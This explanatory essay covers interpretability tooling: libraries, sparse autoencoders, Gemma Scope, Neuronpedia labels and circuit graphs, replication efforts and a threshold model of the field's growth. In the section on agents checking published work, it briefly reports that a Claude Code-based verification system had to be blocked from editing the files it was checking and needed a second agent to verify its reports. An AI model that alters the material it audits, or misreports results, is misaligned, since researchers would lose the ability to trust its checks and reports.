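Libraries save researchers from writing code, but AI agents now write code very cheaply. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, raising three activations in a Llama model makes it write "lie" instead of "truth". The change takes six lines of code the usual way and three with nnsight. Saving three lines hardly matters to someone who has an agent write the program. Agents also make it easier to start a rival library, and Lin's team used AI assistance to build interp-engine.

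So far, the libraries' maintainers are adapting them for AI agents. The November 2026 release of NNsight includes instructions for Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. Larson is developing a tool that has Claude draft the adapter for a new family of models, which may ease the library's oldest bottleneck.

A common library is worth keeping even if agents can write everything from scratch, because any of its users may find a mistake in it, while perhaps nobody else will ever run an agent's private code. This matters because a mistake in a shared library affects many projects instead of one. The library's tests against the original models also spare users from writing their own. Agents would also still be unable to replace the hardware that NDIF provides by writing code.

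Agents may also reduce the need for these libraries by learning enough about a model without looking inside it. Barez and colleagues point out that some interpretability agents rely only on the model's behaviour. They also report that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, don't yet give agents a clear advantage. AuditBench found something similar for sparse autoencoders. If better tools don't change this, agents will have little use for access to activations, however easy it becomes.

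It is also hard to tell how well agents do this research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) had an agent design and run its own experiments on six problems that experts had already solved, and compared its explanations with theirs. But *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) warns that an agent may remember the published answer. The two-name task in GPT-2 small is a particularly poor test because so many people have written about it. The same study found that agents could give useful explanations of a circuit once someone had located it, though no single model was best throughout.

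Agents may be useful sooner for checking existing work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents a system built on Claude Code that reruns the code behind interpretability research to see whether the results hold up. Its developers had to block it from editing the files it was checking, and added a second agent to verify its reports. A system like this could rerun old experiments on the original and corrected versions of a library to find which published results depended on a bug.

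## What do published feature collections and feature browsers let researchers share?

A library like TransformerLens lets anyone save an open model's activations, but these are thousands of numbers for each word, and researchers still have to work out what they stand for. Many use sparse autoencoders for this. Training them takes a lot of computing power, so a few groups now train large collections and publish them.

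### Why single neurons are hard to read

A researcher can start with a single neuron, one of the units that produce a model's activations, by running a large amount of text through the model and reading the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. But Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain that neurons tend to respond to many different concepts, probably because models represent many more concepts than they have neurons. Neurons are also often slightly active, so it is hard to say when one is "on".

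A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. This works as long as the concepts seldom come up together. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 0) for Texas, (0, 1) for cheese and (0.6, 0.8) for baseball. Someone who studied only the second neuron would find passages about cheese and baseball, which are unrelated. Many researchers therefore look for directions, meaning combinations of activations, instead of single neurons.

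Neurons may not be as bad as this suggests. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes each word separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they used the neurons to trace circuits.

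### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one place in a model for one word, encodes them as a list of features, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of *n* activations, f is the list of *M* feature activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. *M* is much larger than *n*, often 32 times or more. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants added to the sums. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a version in which σ sets a feature's sum to zero unless the sum is above that feature's threshold.

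Training adjusts the weights, constants and thresholds to make this quantity small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the penalty for each active feature. McDougall and colleagues mostly use a variant that steers the number of active features towards a target.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions from the earlier example, and the two neurons' activations are x = (3.4, 3.7). The constants are all 0 and the thresholds are all 1.

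| Feature | Encoder weights | Sum for x | Feature activation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, −1) | −0.3 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Cheese | (−1, 1) | 0.3 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Baseball | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and its squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. With λ = 1, the total is 1.25. Using 3.4 of Texas and 3.7 of cheese would rebuild x perfectly, but two active features would bring the total to 2. The autoencoder therefore describes x as baseball, with a small error. The formula doesn't require a feature to make sense to people. Researchers hope that short, accurate descriptions will match real concepts, but they have to check.

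### Why training a full set is expensive

An ordinary autoencoder covers one place in a model, so a full set needs at least one per layer. Each has about 2 × *n* × *M* weights, where *n* is the number of activations it reads per word and *M* is its number of features. The smallest Llama 3.2 model has about a billion weights and 16 layers, with 2,048 activations per word in each layer. An autoencoder with 262,144 features would need about 1.07 billion weights to cover just one of those layers.

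The activations also take up a lot of space. In August 2025, five organisations published a joint study, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and others. It reports that saving the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a Llama model this size takes more than 130 terabytes. That matches a simple calculation, if researchers save the input and output of each MLP at two bytes per number:

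1 billion tokens × 16 layers × 2 × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 131 terabytes

Laboratories can avoid most of this storage by computing activations in small batches as they train. They usually save so many in order to shuffle them, but the joint study found that skipping the shuffling barely affected the final result. A small laboratory can therefore make a set for a small model, though it would be wasteful for every laboratory to make its own.

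### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google released Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, in 2024. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), researchers used it to study the causes of hallucination and to identify secrets stored in a model. The much larger Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. To make it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data, about 850 times as much as in the Llama example, and trained more than a trillion weights, compared with about 44 billion in the five Gemma models combined.

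The collection has four main kinds of component:

| Component | What it does | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites the activations at one place | Every layer of all five sizes |
| Transcoder | Predicts an MLP's output from its input | Every layer of all five sizes |
| Crosscoder | Rewrites activations from several layers together | Four layers of each size |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Predicts the outputs of its own layer's MLP and all later ones | The two smallest sizes |

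Like autoencoders, transcoders use a small number of features, but they describe a step in the model's computation rather than its state at one point. This makes them useful for studying how one feature leads to another.

For most layers, McDougall and colleagues list 12 autoencoders, one for each combination of three places, two sizes (about 16,000 or 260,000 features) and two targets for the number of features active at a time (10 or 100). For a few layers, they go up to a million features. They also made a version of every component for the chat models. They trained these starting from the ordinary models' components rather than from scratch, so researchers can compare features directly and see what chat training changed.

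### Following one feature through Neuronpedia

A downloaded collection contains millions of numbered directions with no explanation of what they mean. Neuronpedia gives each one a web page, so researchers who cite the same address are referring to the same direction. For example, one address combines the model name "gemma-2-2b", the set name "21-gemmascope-transcoder-16k" and the number 5943. It refers to feature 5943 of the 16,384 in a Gemma Scope transcoder for layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B.

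Feature browsers run a model on a large set of texts and display the passages that activate a feature most strongly, to show what the feature responds to. For feature 5943, Neuronpedia uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. Its page for the feature also lists the words that the feature makes the model more likely to write next. The top ten are all city names, starting with Nairobi, London and Dublin.

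A language model writes the feature's label. Feature 5943 has two labels because Neuronpedia changed its labelling method. The old method gave "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code". The new method, which also shows the model the list of likely next words, gave "cities". Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, presents this as an improvement.

The new label may be better only at describing the feature's effect on the output. The feature is active on 3.179 per cent of tokens, or about one in 31. City names are much rarer than that in ordinary text, so the feature must also be active in many places where no city appears. The clumsy old label may better describe what activates it.

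Researchers can search Neuronpedia's labels by meaning, but they may miss a relevant feature if its label is bad. They can also enter a passage and see which features it activates, which works even if the labels are wrong.

The site also lets users steer a model by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Strengthening feature 5943 should make city names more likely. Like activation patching, steering tests whether a change inside the model changes its output.

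### From one feature to a circuit graph

In the circuit graphs that circuit-tracer draws, the points are the words in the prompt, the active features and the possible next words. The lines show how strongly each point directly affects another. Error points represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The software removes the weakest points and lines because the full graph would be unreadable. A user who hovers over feature 5943 in a graph sees the label "cities".

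Neuronpedia's best-known example is the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The correct answer is "Austin", and the graph suggests that the model works out "Texas" from "Dallas" and then combines it with "capital". Lin (2025) tested this in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* by steering groups of features. Weakening the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas". Weakening the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". These results are good evidence for the proposed steps in this sentence, as Lin says, though not proof. They also depend on which features a person chose to group together.

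Users can share which features they selected and how they grouped them by sending the graph's web address, which records both. The teaching slides *Looking Inside Neural Networks* link to the Dallas graph with several points already selected, so students who open it start from the same selection as their teacher. One entry in the address is "20_15589_10", which appears to mean feature 15589 in layer 20 at the word "is".

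### From a labelling game to a common platform

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he turned it into a role-playing game with collectibles and an item shop, in which players wrote explanations of neurons. In early 2024 he dropped the game, which served only one narrow research question, and began to support interpretability researchers more widely. Joseph Bloom, who also helped run TransformerLens, set the new direction.

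Lin published Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, along with data on 11 models and more than 60 million features and similar items. Laboratories can now run private copies of the site and add functions for everyone else. By November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 43 models, counting chat versions separately. It hosted work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Fudan University, and from individuals such as David Chanin, who supplied autoencoders for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Anthropic also helps fund the site.

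Many of the 2026 additions listed in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site's blog, aren't autoencoders of the usual kind:

| Month in 2026 | Addition |
|---|---|
| January | Gemma Scope 2, and a tool for monitoring a chat model's character |
| April | Circuit graphs that include attention |
| May | Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text |
| June | A browser for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models |
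| July | Anthropic's Jacobian lens, another way to examine a model's internal state |
| November | 8.6 million neurons from nine models |

With the November release, the site again covers neurons, its original subject, so researchers who switch from autoencoders to another method can keep using it.

### What several laboratories could and could not reproduce

Anthropic researchers developed circuit graphs and used them in ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because Haiku is a closed model, outsiders could not repeat the experiments. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote circuit-tracer so that people could make similar graphs for open models. Anthropic reports that they used Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2, so they did not need to train their own. The software was originally built on TransformerLens, so it combined earlier work from three groups.

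In the joint study of August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research (the organisation behind Neuronpedia) reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, but they had gaps and some features that nobody could interpret. Small open models also tended to show less interesting behaviour than Haiku. EleutherAI had written its own software for making the graphs, which is a better check than having everyone run circuit-tracer. But some Anthropic researchers worked on both the original experiments and the follow-up.

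Goodfire tested the method on a problem with a partly known answer. When a sentence says that a war lasted from the year 1711 to 17__, GPT-2 small should fill the blank with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and others found neurons that favour later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features to look for the same mechanism. Goodfire found features that respond to larger numbers, without the laborious experiments of the earlier study.

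The match was only partial. One of the most influential features favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11. Together they look more like a list of special cases than the general rule in the earlier study. This may be because Goodfire chose its features from a single sentence, whereas the earlier study combined many.

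Addition caused a similar problem. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Circuit graphs missed this structure and instead showed separate features for different combinations of numbers, like entries in an addition table. Lindsey and colleagues explain that transcoders learn to preserve information but not the geometry that connects it. A graph for 57 + 39 also describes only that sum, not how the model adds in general. In many other graphs, so much of the influence came from error points that nobody could trace the important steps.

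The groups also divided the work of comparing eleven kinds of transcoder. Cross-layer transcoders gave better graphs than single-layer ones, even with the same number of weights. Adding a direct connection from input to output reduced the error but generally made GPT-2's graphs worse. McDougall and colleagues later found that this connection improved the graphs on Gemma 3 1B, though they show the result for just one prompt. The two studies used different models and somewhat different measures, so it isn't clear which result is more general.

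Ordinary circuit graphs don't explain how attention selects which words to draw information from. Methods for adding this explanation existed in August 2025, but nobody had reproduced them on open models. By April 2026, Neuronpedia could make graphs that included it for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, using work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

This is good evidence that shared tools helped researchers build on one another's results, but the five organisations were already working on interpretability. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, but that count, like the libraries' download counts, doesn't show how many users were new to the field.

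### How good are the labels?

WormBase's entries come from published research, while most Neuronpedia labels are a language model's guesses from a few examples. No other method is practical for labelling tens of millions of features, but the guesses for a single feature can disagree badly. Neuronpedia has three labels for feature 11099, which is in the same transcoder as feature 5943: organisations and places, especially in Texas; "technical terms and jargon"; and "Dallas". The feature's top output words include programming terms like "parseFrom", which probably misled the method that produced the jargon label. So the extra information that led to the label "cities" for one feature may have made another feature's label worse.

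Changing the labelling model can also change the label. Neuronpedia's newer method labelled a feature in a different transcoder "general news snippets". A user then requested a label from OpenAI's o3 using the older method, and the result described references to Texas, so at least one of the two labels describes the feature poorly.

Players of the labelling game submitted more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, and half of these explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. By this test, GPT-4 was about as good as the site's volunteers at explaining neurons in 2023. But software also did the scoring, so the result depends on whether its scores reflected the quality of the explanations.

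McDougall and colleagues tested labels by how well they predict when a feature is active. A language model wrote a label from passages that did and didn't activate the feature, then used the label to pick the activating passages out of a mixed list. Features that were active more often had slightly lower scores. This test can catch a label that is too vague or too narrow, but it doesn't test how the feature affects the model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* offers five other ways to score labels. McDougall and colleagues say that researchers still haven't agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

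### Would another training run find the same features?

Feature 5943 exists only in the transcoder that contains it, whereas a yeast gene exists independently of the tools used to study it. Another transcoder for the same layer will also have a feature 5943, but it probably has nothing to do with cities. Researchers also choose the number of features, and one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones in a larger autoencoder. A feature collection therefore can't be complete in the way that a set of gene deletions can.

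Researchers can't reliably reproduce a set of features by training the same autoencoder again, because training starts from random weights and can settle on different directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in their starting weights shared only 30 per cent of their features, though the exact figure depends on how similar two features must be to count as the same. The unshared features aren't necessarily meaningless, since two runs may divide up the same information differently.

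Publishing a single collection lets everyone work with the same features, but it also makes everyone depend on the accidents of one training run. If ten groups study a Gemma Scope feature and agree about it, they have confirmed something about that feature, but not that it would appear in another run. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeat runs with different random starts for some of its components, so researchers can check whether a feature reappears before relying on it.

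Neurons don't have this problem because they are part of the model itself. If Arora and colleagues are right that neurons can describe a model just as sparsely, Neuronpedia's 8.6 million neurons may be a more stable common reference than its autoencoder features, though they would still need reliable labels.

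## Did shared tools tip interpretability into rapid growth?

A circuit graph on Neuronpedia depends on an open model, a published set of transcoders and at least one free library, usually from different groups. Each of these resources made the next one easier to build. They also help newcomers run a first experiment, and some of those newcomers later publish their own tools. If this feedback loop is strong enough, a field could stay small for years and then, after a single push, keep growing by itself.

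### A simple model of a tipping point

This model uses invented numbers and leaves out most of what matters in real research. It only illustrates when shared resources can and can't start a field's growth.

Imagine 1,000 research groups that might take up a new subject. Each puts its own value on a first project, and the values range evenly from 0 to V. Without shared resources the project costs 2V, so even the keenest group would lose by starting. With a stock K of usable models, code and data, the cost falls to

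2V ÷ (1 + K)

A group enters if its value exceeds the cost. At K = 3, for example, the cost is 0.5V, and the 500 groups with higher values enter. Nobody enters until K passes 1. Above that, the number of groups is

N = 1,000 × (1 − 2 ÷ (1 + K))

Resources break and go out of date, so someone has to keep replacing them. Suppose the active groups do this, and N groups sustain a stock of 9N/1,000. The field is in a steady state when that stock attracts exactly N groups. Writing x for N/1,000, this means

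x = 1 − 2 ÷ (1 + 9x), or 9x² − 8x + 1 = 0

The solutions are x = (8 ± √28) ÷ 18, which is 0.1505 or 0.7384. The field can therefore stay at just over 150 groups or at about 738. It can also stay at zero, because without groups there is no stock and so nobody enters.

The lower figure is a threshold: 151 groups are enough for growth and 150 are not. This table follows two fields that start on either side of it, with the groups reconsidering each round:

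| Round | Field that starts with 140 groups | Field that starts with 160 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 180 |
| 2 | 17 | 237 |
| 3 | 0 | 362 |
| 4 | 0 | 530 |
| 5 | 0 | 653 |

The larger field eventually grows to 738 groups. Near the threshold, one extra group adds enough to the stock of resources to attract about three more in the next round, so small differences grow. Near 738, an extra group attracts only about 0.3 of another, because resources are already plentiful and the groups that have not joined have little interest in the subject.

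### Two ways to start growth, and one way to lose it

Someone outside the field could build up the stock before any group enters, but it has to exceed about 1.35, the level that a field at the threshold sustains. A stock of 1.4 attracts 167 groups, which can sustain 1.5, so growth continues even if the original stock disappears. A stock of 1.3 attracts 130 groups, but they sustain only 1.17 and the field dies out. A funder who stops slightly too early could therefore spend the money without producing a lasting field.

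The other way is to lower the initial cost of a first project done without shared resources. If that cost falls from 2V to 0.9V, the 100 keenest groups enter at once. The equation becomes 9x² − 8x − 0.1 = 0, whose only positive solution is 0.901, so the threshold disappears and the field grows to about 901 groups. A cut to 1.2V would not start growth by itself, but it would lower the threshold to about 26 groups.

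The same loop can also shrink a field. Suppose resources go out of date faster, as open AI models do, so that each group sustains only half as much stock. With the original cost of 2V, the equation becomes 4.5x² − 3.5x + 1 = 0, which has no real solution because 3.5² is less than 4 × 4.5. A field of 738 groups shrinks to 537, then 415, 303, 154 and zero. A fall of about 35 per cent in the stock per group is enough to remove the high state. Just before that point, the field still has more than 400 groups, so its size gives little warning of the collapse.

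A field is less vulnerable to this when new groups can enter easily. If a first project requires 0.9V without any tools, halving the stock per group only reduces the field from 901 groups to about 805.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists call the underlying pattern increasing returns to adoption, meaning that the more people use something, the more it offers the next user. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined two technologies that improve with use. Adopters arrive in random order, some preferring one technology and some the other. If one technology gets far enough ahead by chance, even people who would have preferred the other choose it. For example, if a person's preference is worth 10 units and each earlier adopter adds 0.5, that person chooses the rival once it leads by more than 20 adopters. Arthur published a later version as *Competing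 Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the typewriter keyboard as a historical example. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. But touch typing developed on that keyboard, so typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. Arthur and David both explain which of several systems wins when people have to choose one. Kohler's account of fly mapping describes a similar loop within a single system, in which work on one mutant turned up others.

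The model above is closer to the one in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985), which also spreads buyers' basic valuations evenly and lets people buy nothing. One of the paper's examples is computers, which are worth more when many people own compatible ones because more software becomes available. Katz and Shapiro found that the same costs and preferences can lead to several outcomes, depending on what buyers expect. This suggests a third way to start a field, since groups might enter because they trust that tools are coming. The model above leaves this out because its groups consider only the current stock of tools.

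*Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms* (ten Kate and Niels, 2024) calls this threshold critical mass. A network slightly above it grows by itself, and one slightly below it collapses. *The Economics of Networks* describes the same three sizes: zero, an unstable middle size and a large stable size. However, a telephone is useless to its only owner, so a low price alone can't start a telephone network. Making entry easier can start growth in the model because a first project has some value even if nobody else is in the field. This seems true of interpretability, since one person working alone can learn something from GPT-2 small.

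The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that their field has applied such models too freely, because ownership and contracts can solve many of the problems the models describe. For example, a company that owned a research tool could give it to the first users and charge later ones, so it would have a reason to push the field past the threshold. Developers of free libraries can't recover their costs this way. A foundation or AI company that benefits from the whole field could recover them indirectly, which may be partly why companies release research tools.

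### How fast interpretability has grown

Estimates of the field's size vary widely with the definition and sources used. For 2024, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 23 publications under "mechanistic interpretability" in Scopus, a database of academic literature. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found 27 papers on that topic at five leading AI conferences. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data project on the forum LessWrong, found 257 on arXiv by also searching for sparse autoencoders and probing. *Mechanist* (2026) uses a still broader definition and includes about 13,000 papers and blog posts from all years.

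The three yearly counts differ less in their growth. Each at least doubled between 2023 and 2024, with the Scopus count rising from 9 to 23, the conference count from 13 to 27 and the arXiv count from 125 to 257.

The arXiv series is the longest, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also counts papers on AI safety as a whole:

| Year | Interpretability papers | AI safety papers | Shared resources released | Other events |
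|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | – | – | "Circuits" research on image models |
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | – | "Transformer Circuits" research on language models |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | TransformerLens | ChatGPT, late in the year |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | Pythia, Neuronpedia | – |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | Gemma Scope (July) | Anthropic's "Scaling Monosemanticity" (May) |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | Neuronpedia's code, circuit-tracer, Gemma Scope 2 | Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers (March) |

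Meetings grew too. The first specialist workshop, at the ICML conference in 2024, received more than 140 paper submissions, according to NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025). The second, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a proposal to ICML for a third workshop in 2026. These figures don't give a growth rate, because one is for submissions and the other is for attendance.

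The most direct measure of rapid growth would be the number of new authors each year, along with how many of them use other groups' tools. Nobody appears to have published these figures. Downloads of libraries like SAELens have risen steeply, but they don't measure either number.

### Do the dates fit?

The number of interpretability papers doubled in 2021, before TransformerLens, Pythia or any of the feature collections existed, so those tools can't have started the rise. Shared models may have helped, since GPT-2 and BERT were already open, but the rise was only 35 papers, and "Circuits" had just appeared and may have contributed too.

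From 2022 the timing fits the model better. The number of papers grew by 17 per cent that year, then by 54, 106 and 156 per cent in the next three years. Growth in the model also speeds up for a while after a field passes its threshold. The delay before newcomers publish roughly fits too. With an apprenticeship of 1.4 to 5 years, people whom TransformerLens attracted in late 2022 would start publishing between 2024 and 2027.

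But AI safety as a whole grew just as fast. Its papers increased about 10.9-fold between 2021 and 2025, compared with 9.5-fold for interpretability. There were about 20 interpretability papers for every 100 safety papers in 2021, 12 in 2024 and 17 in 2025. Interpretability grew more slowly than AI safety as a whole in the first two years after TransformerLens, and had made up only part of the difference by 2025.

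Comparing interpretability with other safety research can understate the effect of shared tools, because other safety researchers also use open models. If Llama helped both groups equally, the comparison would miss its effect. It should miss less of the effect of TransformerLens or Gemma Scope, which few people outside interpretability need. The search terms, however, may overstate the tools' effect. They include "sparse autoencoders", so a researcher who would have published anyway enters the count by adopting that method.

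The conference figures are more favourable. Between 2023 and 2025, papers on mechanistic interpretability rose 7.7-fold, from 13 to 100, while papers on language models rose 3.9-fold, from 944 to 3,720. Mechanistic interpretability papers therefore roughly doubled relative to language-model papers. Some of that relative growth probably reflects a change of name, because Khanbayov and Kurban took topics from titles and authors' keywords, and the older label "interpretability" peaked at only 4.4 times its 2022 level. Total papers at the five conferences rose 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025.

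Khanbayov and Kurban argue that many AI topics stay marginal for years and then surge, which they compare to a phase transition such as water freezing. A sudden surge doesn't show what caused it, even if it resembles the threshold model. Language-model papers surged after ChatGPT, for instance, and one popular product could cause such a surge without any feedback loop among researchers.

They also expect mechanistic interpretability to reach 300 to 500 conference papers a year by 2027, partly because its recent growth matches a pattern that preceded earlier surges. They tested the pattern on topics from 2022. Of the 71 that matched it, only 19 at least tripled in the next three years, though that is twice the rate for topics in general.

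### Other explanations for the growth

More capable AI is the strongest rival explanation. Sharkey and colleagues connect the rise of mechanistic interpretability with models like GPT-3, which could handle such varied tasks that researchers wanted to know how they solved whole classes of problems. Earlier researchers had mostly asked why a model made a single decision. ChatGPT then interested many more people in the question. Khanbayov and Kurban add that the use of AI in medicine and law increases demand for explanations.

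Interest in language models, unlike tools for looking inside them, could also explain why neighbouring fields grew. AI governance has nothing like Gemma Scope, but the governance grants tracked in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. However, shared tools and interest in language models aren't fully separate causes, because competition after ChatGPT probably encouraged companies to release the open models that interpretability now depends on.

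The effects of influential papers are harder to separate from those of tools because the two often came out together. Anthropic published "Scaling Monosemanticity", which found millions of features in one of its models, in May 2024, and Google released Gemma Scope two months later. Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers appeared in March 2025, and Neuronpedia announced circuit-tracer that June. If newcomers take at least 1.4 years to publish, a gap of two or three months is far too short to separate the effects. The papers may have given people ideas that the tools let them pursue, so growth could have needed both.

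Training programmes also overlap with tools, so an account of the field's growth that considered only tools would credit them with some of the effect of training. MATS, which gives new AI safety researchers mentors and a ten-week research project, included interpretability in its summer 2024 cohort. It trained people who could use tools and at least one person who helped to build them, a co-founder of Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia.

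Hiring by companies probably matters, but good figures are lacking. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists 24 new safety organisations in 2024, including six that work on interpretability, such as Goodfire and Transluce. It also says that it covers recent years in more detail, which inflates the apparent rise. A new company may enlarge the field by hiring engineers from outside it, or may only hire interpretability researchers away from universities.

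Funding could explain more of interpretability's growth than the total in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* suggests. The paper finds only $1.04 million in grants for interpretability, out of about $764 million for AI safety, and concludes that attention to the subject has far outpaced its funding. Its interpretability figure must be much too low, since the US government's grant to NDIF alone is $9 million. The figure also leaves out AI companies' spending on their own interpretability teams, the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, and general grants that pay for training.

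Donations didn't follow the growth closely either. Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder, spent $81.7 million on technical AI safety in 2021 and about $28 million in 2024, while the number of papers rose sixfold. People trained with the 2021 money could have published in 2024, so these figures only count against the idea that each year's donations produced that year's papers.

Interpretability was already growing before the shared tools appeared, and neighbouring fields grew too. The tools may well have added to the growth, especially from 2024, but a tipping point isn't needed to explain the yearly totals. General interest in language models could account for most of the growth, and new names, influential papers and training could account for much of the rest.

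### Who supplies the tools?

The threshold model also requires the field's own groups to sustain the resources. If outsiders supply everything, there is no feedback loop. With a fixed outside stock of 4, 600 groups enter the field in the model. Doubling the stock to 8 raises that number to 778, and the field disappears if the supply stops. The number of groups then follows the supply, though a historian looking only at dates might still see a field grow rapidly after a resource arrives.

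Some of interpretability's shared resources are improved by the researchers they attract, while others depend little on newcomers. Joseph Bloom, for example, used TransformerLens and then went on to help run the library, and such work can attract more users. But Meta, Alibaba and Google supply most of the open models, and they would have commercial reasons to do so even if nobody studied the models' internals. A newly arrived university group also could not have produced anything on the scale of Gemma Scope 2.

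The field therefore seems partly able to sustain its own software, but it depends heavily on companies for models and large feature collections. Developers can add an adapter to a library when a new model comes out, but Gemma Scope's features don't transfer to Gemma 3, so Google had to train a new collection. If companies stopped making these collections, the existing ones could stop being useful within a few years, while the libraries would remain usable.

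### A test that researchers could run

Researchers could learn more by comparing open models that have received a public feature collection with others of similar size and age that have not. If collections attract research, the number of papers studying the internals of the first group should increase more after the release than the number studying the second. This is the same difference-in-differences method used with mice and cell lines.

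The data can be collected. Neuronpedia dates its updates, including the November 2025 addition of features for Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller gpt-oss model. Some collections may have been available to download before they appeared there, so researchers would have to check when each was released. The method Dong and colleagues used to identify the models each paper studied could also identify papers that examine activations. The count should include papers that use probing and patching as well as autoencoders, because the number of papers using a collection will inevitably rise once it exists.

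They should also allow for each model's general popularity, since companies and volunteers tend to build tools for models that people already like. Papers that use a model without looking inside it give a rough measure of this. These figures are invented:

| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a collection: papers that look inside | 40 | 90 | 2.25 |
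| Same model: other papers | 400 | 600 | 1.5 |
| Model without a collection: papers that look inside | 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
| Same model: other papers | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |

Comparing only the papers that look inside gives 2.25 ÷ 1.5 = 1.5, an apparent effect of 50 per cent. But the first model was also becoming more popular for other purposes. Allowing for that gives

(2.25 ÷ 1.5) ÷ (1.5 ÷ 1.2) = 1.2

or an effect of 20 per cent. With counts this small, even that could easily be chance. If papers appear independently of one another, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 36 per cent to a rise of about 124 per cent. It would take at least a dozen such pairs to tell a 20 per cent effect from zero. Neuronpedia's 43 models may provide a dozen pairs, but many are chat versions of others and aren't independent evidence.

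Gemma 2 would be a poor choice despite its popularity, because it came out only about a month before Gemma Scope, which leaves almost no earlier period for comparison. Gemma 3 has a longer one, since it had been available for about nine months when Gemma Scope 2 arrived. But the model it is compared with would have to stay in use for long enough afterwards, and open models often don't.

For a second comparison, researchers could compare model families that the TransformerLens library supported early with requested families that it added later, in many cases only in version 3.0. Requests show that people wanted to study both groups, which removes part of the selection problem, although the maintainers may have started with the families in highest demand.

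No study of either kind seems to have appeared. As with the mice, even a clear positive result might only mean that researchers had switched from one model to another, so a study would also have to count authors who had never published on interpretability before.

It could then test for the loop directly by following these newcomers for a few years. Some will release code, features or data that bring in more newcomers. If each new group brings in more than one other on average, growth can sustain itself, whereas an average of 0.3 would mean growth still depends on outside causes. The hard part would be tracing which tools each newcomer had used.

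## What does a field lose by settling on a common system?

A field can grow while the range of things it studies shrinks. Researchers who all use one organism or AI model may discover facts that hold only for that one. They may also stop asking questions that their shared tools can't answer, a loss that is harder to see because experiments that were never done don't appear in the published record.

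### Convenient animals and ordinary ones

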